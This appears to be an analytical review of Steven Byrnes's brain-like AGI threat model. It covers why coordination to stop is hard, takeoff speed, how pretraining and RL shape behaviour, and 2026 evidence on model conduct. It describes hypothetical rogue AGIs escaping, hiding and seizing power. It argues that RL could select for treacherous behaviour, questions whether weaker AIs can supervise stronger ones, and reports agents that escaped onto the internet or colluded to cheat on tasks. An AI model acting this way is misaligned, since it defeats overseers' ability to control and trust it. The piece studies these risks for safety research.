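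### Why researchers would keep building

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect that many groups could train this kind of AGI. Researchers tend to publish their ideas, and better software and teaching make those ideas easier to use. He also points to the several billion graphics chips (GPUs) already spread around the world, the thousands of skilled researchers with no common oversight, and secret military laboratories. The number of groups matters because a single careless one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 groups independently had a 0.1% chance of releasing a dangerous AGI in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But having that many groups is much less plausible if AGI needs a giant data centre that only a few companies can afford.

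A convincing argument that this kind of AGI could never be safe might persuade people to stop building it. Byrnes doesn't expect one, because "wanting to help the human" looks like a possible setting of the value function and there are many plausible ideas for achieving it. In the comments, he sketches an AGI that does nothing whenever it expects a plan to turn out badly, with a detector that gives a low score to anything resembling murder, deception or "things that respectable people don't normally do". The design works if the detector never misses a catastrophe, a condition Byrnes jokingly says is met "magically".

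The next difficulty is finding out whether such a detector works. Byrnes expects an AGI's final values to depend in a messy way on the reward function, the environment and how the AGI thinks, so the only reliable test may be to build the machine and let it run. A closed test environment would help less than it seems to, because the AGI will keep learning after it leaves. In 2026 he compared this to raising children, who often behave as their parents want while they live at home, then adopt different habits and beliefs after years in a distant city. He starts from the assumption that the real world and the reward function will determine an adult AGI's values, and that its "childhood" will hardly matter. He also supports inspecting the AGI's internal state, but its millions of concepts would keep changing, and a firm that kept pausing its AGI to inspect them could fall behind one that didn't.

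These three conditions make it hard for the field to agree to stop. When a team has a new idea, nobody can show that it is safe or that it is hopeless, and the only way to settle the argument is to run the dangerous experiment. If enough teams are able to run it, the most optimistic will. Removing any one condition would make agreement easier. A proof that the design can't be safe would justify a ban, an easy and trustworthy test would rule out bad ideas, and a handful of teams could negotiate. But governments can restrict a technology without proof that it is unsafe, and a test can be worth having even if it catches only some failures. This is a strong argument that coordination would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible.

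A safer design would let researchers avoid this dispute. Byrnes thought they were unlikely to have one, because nobody yet knew how to build AGI and people would surely find one way before they found several. That is true, but it leaves open which design will come first and how long the second would take.

### A series of accidents

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Byrnes assumed a slow takeoff, lasting years, because he thought a fast one would be even worse and that his argument should work in the easier case.

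In Byrnes's scenario, groups around the world keep trying to build an AGI they can control. Some of their AGIs escape, spread across the internet and improve themselves. Accidents become more serious over a period of years while people fail to agree on a response, until the damage is irreversible. By then somebody may have built an aligned AGI, but the rogue ones could have a long head start and may have kept their existence secret. They can also do things that an aligned AGI wouldn't, such as stealing resources, spreading disinformation, and causing wars, pandemics and blackouts. And they don't have to get many people with different beliefs to agree before they act.

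Several commenters doubted that visible accidents would happen. One thought that early systems would be too incapable to cause serious ones, and that later systems would be smart enough to wait until they could win. Another imagined an AI that escapes a laboratory unnoticed, spends years gathering power on the internet, and wipes out humanity before anyone can respond. Byrnes replied that an early AGI might not be able to hide and wait. It might need a supercomputer when few are vulnerable, know only one way to break in, and leave traces that security experts could follow. It might also improve itself slowly, with the first version taking two years to train and the next taking 18 months. An AGI could also cause harm without planning to deceive anyone, if its goals were close enough to the right ones to seem fine in tests but went wrong in other situations.

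Byrnes added that the disagreement didn't affect what to do, since a hidden escape would be even worse than a visible one and both call for the same research in advance. That is a reasonable argument for the research, but the difference matters a great deal for politics. A patient AGI would leave the public and governments without the warnings that visible accidents would give them to act on.

One commenter was more worried about an AGI that never leaves the institution that built it. It would be charming and well-behaved, and the institution would rely on its advice more and more, until it was "the power behind the throne". Byrnes agreed that an AGI on a good supercomputer would have every reason to stay there, as well as to copy itself elsewhere. Another commenter, who was new to the subject, found this unrealistic because they expected incidents with narrower systems, such as AI for investment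 or military strategy, to make people more careful first. The original commenter replied that companionship AIs, at least, would already be engaging and persuasive, so by the time they mattered, an AI that could gain power through persuasion would soon follow.

The same commenter was about 80% confident that things would go fairly well if even one of several competing AI factions had human values, because the factions would probably compromise rather than fight. Byrnes wasn't confident either way. One proposal is for AIs to compromise by merging their utility functions, but his AGI doesn't have one. The factions could inspect each other's code instead, but they might not understand it, and an AGI that signed an agreement could have a hidden backup copy ready to break the agreement.

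Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) gives a different reason for hope. If aligning roughly human-level AIs is cheap and easy, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help contain them. In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, rogue AGIs spread while alignment is still unsolved. Whether one aligned faction is enough therefore depends largely on whether aligned or misaligned AGIs come first.

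### From slow to sudden takeoff

In 2021 Byrnes told a commenter that he hadn't thought much about how fast takeoff would be, but by June 2025 he was arguing for a sudden takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" means a leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, which is AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every domain. Byrnes expects the leap to come from a new kind of AI that resembles the brain, not from large language models.

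Byrnes thinks that this AI will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming GPU could run it at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this AI would take less than 2 × 10²². A single GPU might need many months, but he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence, and monitoring large data centres would give governments little control over them.

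The team could also be small. Once the new AI does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the gap to last two years at most, and thinks a single training run might close it.

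Byrnes bases these numbers on what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The human cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Someone who worked out how the cortex learns could build a version with more neurons, run it faster and make many copies. Byrnes also thinks that most of the work comes before the new AI looks useful. Language models became useful early because they learned from human writing, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to reach human understanding on its own, much as AlphaZero learned Go without human games. By the time it did, he argues, it would have nearly everything it needed to go further. AI that improves its own design could speed this up, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

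In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that the transition would be slower. He expects developers to build weaker and less efficient versions of the new AI first, run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models. He thinks somebody would use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also thinks a simple core doesn't make progress quick, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model and the field still took years to develop it.

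Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations in playing strength, took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expected AI that matches top human experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

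Byrnes answered that his 0 to 30 person-years start only when the new AI does impressive things that language models can't. Weaker versions could exist for years before then without contradicting his estimate. He also doubted that adding imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated what others said, instead of asking what they meant, would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from others in ways that developers could exploit more fully in a machine.

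Technologies usually start out crude and expensive, which supports Greenblatt's account more than Byrnes's. Byrnes's account rests on the brain, which shows that an efficient general learner is possible but not how quickly engineers would get from a poor copy to a good one. He argues that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck slowed the final stage without stopping the earlier one, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. His not seeing one is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built. Language models might also discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as ordinary research tools do, and he isn't sure it would matter if they did more.

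A sudden takeoff would change the 2021 scenario considerably. Many more groups could build the AGI. There might also be no series of accidents to learn from, because Byrnes now expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing. A sudden takeoff would also weaken the hope that aligned AIs could keep rogue ones in check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects gradual progress, has suggested that aligned AIs could use up the opportunities for gaining power before a rogue AI got to them. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence would find enormous opportunities that weaker AIs had missed, and compared them to a pile of gunpowder the size of Mount Everest. At best, he hopes that one group with a secret lead would use it to run safety tests, which might provide months of extra time. Early in 2026, Liron Shapira asked him on the podcast *Doom Debates* for his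 "P(doom)", the probability that AI brings catastrophe, and he said 90% if he had to pick a number.

### What Byrnes wanted people to do

The 2021 post ends with three recommendations. The most general is to do urgent research on AGI safety now, which Byrnes emphasized by cross-posting the piece as *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*. He thought the research should start now even if AGI were certainly a century away. Some measures get harder with time, such as persuading everyone to abandon one route to AGI for a very different one. Others can't be rushed, such as working out the field's basic concepts or building a scientific consensus. A sudden takeoff would make the deadline even earlier, because alignment methods and safe testing procedures would have to be ready while the new AI still looked like a curiosity. Byrnes doesn't expect that AI to do the work for us, because he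 thinks that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task.

He also wanted some researchers to plan specifically for the architecture in the post, including how to align, control, inspect, test and use it. Many existing safety ideas applied with small changes, but nobody had a workable plan. Finally, he recommended studying the neocortex and the structures that work with it as a prototype of this kind of algorithm, particularly how reward changes the value function. The same knowledge could help people build such an AGI, a risk he considered manageable.

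## Whether AGI will be built this way

Byrnes's warnings apply only if somebody builds AGI as a planner that learns from reward. One commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* expected a simpler system to come first. A good enough predictor of human text could guess what a mathematician would say next, so it could suggest useful intermediate results to a program that searches for proofs. Researchers could then use the system to work out how to build a safe AGI. The commenter thought it would need no separate value function, because mathematicians can tell good ideas from bad ones and a system that predicts them well must learn to do the same.

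Byrnes answered that choosing what to think about is much like choosing an action. Someone stuck on an equation has far too many possible next thoughts to try. A mathematician learns from experience which kinds of thought help in which situations, and Byrnes doubted that a machine could make much progress on new problems unless it learned this by RL. The commenter replied that human mathematicians also work by matching new problems to patterns they have seen before. Byrnes objected that humanity started out with no mathematics to match against. He suggested connecting GPT-3 to a theorem prover as a test, but didn't expect it to work except perhaps on toy examples.

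Developers have since combined the two approaches. They first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust it with RL. RL from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. The newer RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. The commenter was right that predicting text would give a machine a great deal of mathematical skill, and Byrnes was right that RL would add to it. Neither point settles how much of a model's behavior comes from pretraining and how much from RL, and Byrnes's later case for pessimism depends on that.

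### Imitation and reward

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain works like language model pretraining. When a model sees that the next letter in a text is "a", training makes it more likely to output "a" in the same context, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches someone else speak also learns to predict the sounds, but the prediction doesn't include the commands their own mouth needs to make them. People imitate others only when they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

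On this view, a model that learns human skills by imitating the people who wrote its training text also tends to pick up the desires and habits behind that text, including human decency. Byrnes therefore agrees with most alignment researchers that current models are not secretly plotting against their users, and he thinks the models' friendly behavior is real evidence of this.

A brain-like AGI would not get its goals this way. Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns how to get ice cream and something about what Ahmed wants, but gains no new reason to want anything. Most people also feel some urge to fit in or sympathy for Ahmed, which Byrnes attributes to the brain's reward function. Without similar rewards, an AGI would learn about kindness as one more fact about people, which it could use to manipulate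 them.

Programmers could in principle supply such rewards, and Byrnes is more hopeful about this than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which produced innate drives that then shaped what each person came to want. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, which removes the first step. He guesses that the genome's recipe for compassion and respect for norms would amount to dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, though nobody knows what those lines are.

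### How much comes from pretraining?

Byrnes claims that when a current model does something impressive, 99% of the explanation is that a human would do the same in similar circumstances. He supports this with figures, which he admits are partly made up, for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column of the table converts these figures into doublings of the chance of success.

| After this stage | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings added |
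|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL from verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for 156 of about 164 doublings, or 95%. Byrnes infers that RL mostly selects among the model's existing patterns of behavior rather than building new ones. He adds that RL changes the weights much less than pretraining does. RLHF uses far less computing power and often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. RLVR uses more, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts rather than updating the weights.

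The figures illustrate his idea well but are weak evidence for it. Much of the improvement from 10⁻⁵⁰ comes from learning to write sentences and equations at all. The two RL stages raise the chance of success from one in a thousand to nearly one in three, which for a user is most of the difference between a useless tool and a useful one. RL's share could also be much larger for a proof no human has found. If pretraining left the chance at 10⁻²⁰ and RL on many easier problems then raised it to 10%, RL would account for 19 of the 49 factors of ten, or 39%. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb might fail as RLVR grows, and says that people should worry more about deception if it does.

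### Why more RL could mean more scheming

Byrnes sorts a model's possible behavior into three kinds: nice behavior that stays nice, behavior that is nice only until there is a chance for betrayal, and behavior that is grumpy or incoherent. Pretraining produces much more of the first kind than the second, because people who behave well in internet text don't usually turn out to be plotting something. RLHF then removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behavior. Raters can't tell the other two kinds apart, so RLHF makes both more common and leaves the ratio between them about the same.

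RLVR selects for success by any means the checking program accepts. Byrnes expects this to favor treacherous behavior over behavior that stays nice, because an agent willing to lie, cheat or gather extra resources has more ways to succeed. Suppose behavior that stays nice starts out 20 times as common as treacherous behavior, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each by its success rate. If treacherous behavior succeeds 10% more often, it becomes the more common of the two after 32 rounds, since 1.1³² is about 21.

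The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the 10%. If the developers catch cheating often enough, training makes treachery rarer. Byrnes speaks of an "exchange rate" between gains in competence and increases in scheming. He thinks developers can improve it, for instance by fixing the faulty training tasks that let early models succeed by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can make models more competent without any increase in scheming. His evidence that greater competence was already bringing more scheming in 2025 included reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. One can't tell from such reports whether the models were scheming or had only learned to exploit bad tests.

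### The case that AGI will grow out of current models

Many researchers expect AGI to come from further work on language models, and think the good behavior of current models is a reason for hope. Matthew Barnett, whom Byrnes quotes, pointed out that GPT-4 could follow basic instructions, tell moral from immoral actions fairly reliably, and generally do what he intended rather than what he literally asked. Barnett took this as evidence that getting a machine to understand human values is easier than earlier writers on AI risk had suggested. Liron Shapira described a similar change of mind when he interviewed Byrnes in early 2026, after using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Shapira had expected a capable agent to be hard to stop once it started on a task, but Claude Code worked for a while, finished, and waited for the next instruction. He still expected this to change with more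 powerful AI.

In the strongest version of this argument, developers already have a system that understands what people want and mostly does it, so they don't need to solve alignment for an unfamiliar kind of mind. They can make this system more capable in small steps, checking its behavior and correcting problems at each one. They also have a commercial reason to continue this way, since a machine that learned from scratch would first have to catch up with what language models have already learned. Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that in over a decade, nothing about how people build AI had really changed in a way that mattered for alignment.

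Ryan Greenblatt, who also disputes Byrnes's account of takeoff, criticized *Foom & Doom 2* in its comments. He agrees that a system like MuZero and a language model can differ greatly in how hard they are to align. But he expects many of the same methods to work on both, including RLHF, interpretability (inspecting a model's internal workings) and control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do). He also expects developers to move gradually from one design to the other, for example by using a language model as a component of a system like MuZero. He notes that the field's earlier move from game-playing RL agents to language models did not greatly disrupt the trend in benchmark scores.

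Byrnes disagrees most sharply about RLHF. He considers it light training that makes a pretrained model more cooperative without changing it much. If developers train a language model too hard against a reward based on human ratings, it exploits flaws in the reward and starts printing something like "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. A brain-like AGI would be incompetent without strong RL training, and he expects that training to make it exploit the same kinds of flaws through intelligent plans.

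He also doubts that developers could have weaker, trusted AIs supervise a stronger one. Suppose an AGI has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company. Each decision builds on what it has learned in that time, so a supervisor can't judge one decision without learning most of it too. Checking one decision in a thousand would take almost as much work as checking them all. And as the supervisor learned to think about the business in the same new ways, its own goals might shift. These problems make it hard to judge whether a decision is wise, but they matter much less for noticing that an AGI has opened a secret bank account or copied itself to another server.

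Byrnes doesn't think AGI can be built out of language models. If it can, he expects those AGIs to invent the more dangerous kind, unless they are wiser and better at cooperating than people. His most important reply is that developers would probably have to remove whatever makes current models safe, by relying much more on RL and adding continual learning. If so, part of his threat model would extend to machines that don't resemble the one he described in 2021. His reply also makes the dispute easier to test, because developers have been increasing the role of RL and anyone can look at how the resulting models behave.

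### What models could do by the end of 2026

In January 2026, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes wrote that the safety benefits of imitation are tied to a limit on ability. He claimed that language models can't really "figure things out" beyond what humans already know, the way human societies can. He added that billions of today's models would not invent language and science from scratch, even in thousands of years.

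Ten months later, AI systems solved a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two numbers computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant, but the proofs show that no method can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical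 arguments line by line.

No training text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so this is strong evidence against the idea that AI descended from language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. It also makes the 2021 commenter's plan, in which a predictor suggests steps and a program checks them, look much better than it did when GPT-3 was the best model.

Byrnes can still defend a narrower claim. Mathematics is unusually well suited to RLVR because a program can check a proof and return a reliable reward. A machine that discovers new mathematics after extensive RL also fits what he said in 2021 about learning which thoughts are worth having. The proofs alone aren't enough to determine how much of the ability came from RL. But if much of it did, language models can be trained to make original discoveries, and developers have less reason to look for a completely different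 design.

His other example is a company that an AI founds and grows unaided over several years. Shapira pressed him on long tasks like this in their interview, citing charts from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. Shapira said that models could now handle tasks of several hours, perhaps as many as fourteen. By the end of the year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, roughly 700 times Shapira's highest figure. Programming tasks also usually have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas a founder has to decide what to make, persuade people to buy it, and recover from mistakes that may take months to show. Progress on long software tasks makes Byrnes's example more plausible, but it doesn't show that a model could build a company unaided.

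In the interview, Byrnes said he no longer says that language models will "plateau", because the word implies that they would stop improving altogether, and even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that in some respects language models will never match a human brain. He added that he had never had a firm view of how far they would get, but that their present abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. His revised position is harder to refute, because any new achievement could fall in an area where he allows for progress.

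### How those models behaved

The evidence on conduct is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined several cases in which its models caused trouble outside the company during security tests. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

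This kind of recklessness is roughly what one would expect if training rewards success with too little regard for how the model achieves it. It is also evidence against the hope that decency learned from human text will reliably restrain an agent working on a task. But scheming involves deception, and these models apparently didn't try to hide what they were doing. That is only moderate evidence that they weren't scheming, because investigators might miss skilful deception.

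Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, are more pessimistic about the year. They describe agents at OpenAI that got out onto the internet and groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. All three argue publicly that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their short summary selects the events that best support this. Even so, gathering resources to finish a task is the kind of behavior that instrumental convergence predicts, and it appeared in systems that were first trained to imitate people.

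None of this reveals much about how a brain-like AGI would behave. If Byrnes is right that language models behave decently because they learned from human text, we can't expect the same of a machine that never imitates anyone. Nor does their bad behavior confirm his prediction about such a machine, because it would have different goals and acquire them differently. The incidents matter more for his claim that further RL will make language models more dangerous. To test that claim properly, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of RL and compare how often they deceive people.

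### Byrnes's position at the end of 2026

Byrnes (2026) writes in *My AGI safety research*, his annual review published on 4 December, that his main threat model is the same as it was in 2019. He copied the summary, with small changes, from the previous year's review. In that earlier review, he still expects somebody to reverse-engineer or reinvent the cortex's learning algorithm, which he considers more powerful than language models.

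Byrnes is much less definite about when such an AGI will arrive. In the January revision of his series, he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051, but added that it might take less than 5 years or more than 25.

Byrnes told Shapira that the RL branch of AI had become "kind of a forgotten backwater", but he expects and fears that it will grow. In July 2026 he published an FAQ titled *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. He told Shapira that people who expect language models to wipe out humanity should work on making them safe. He doubts that language models could kill everyone and then run the world by themselves, and his time is limited, so he works on the kind of AGI that he expects to come after them.
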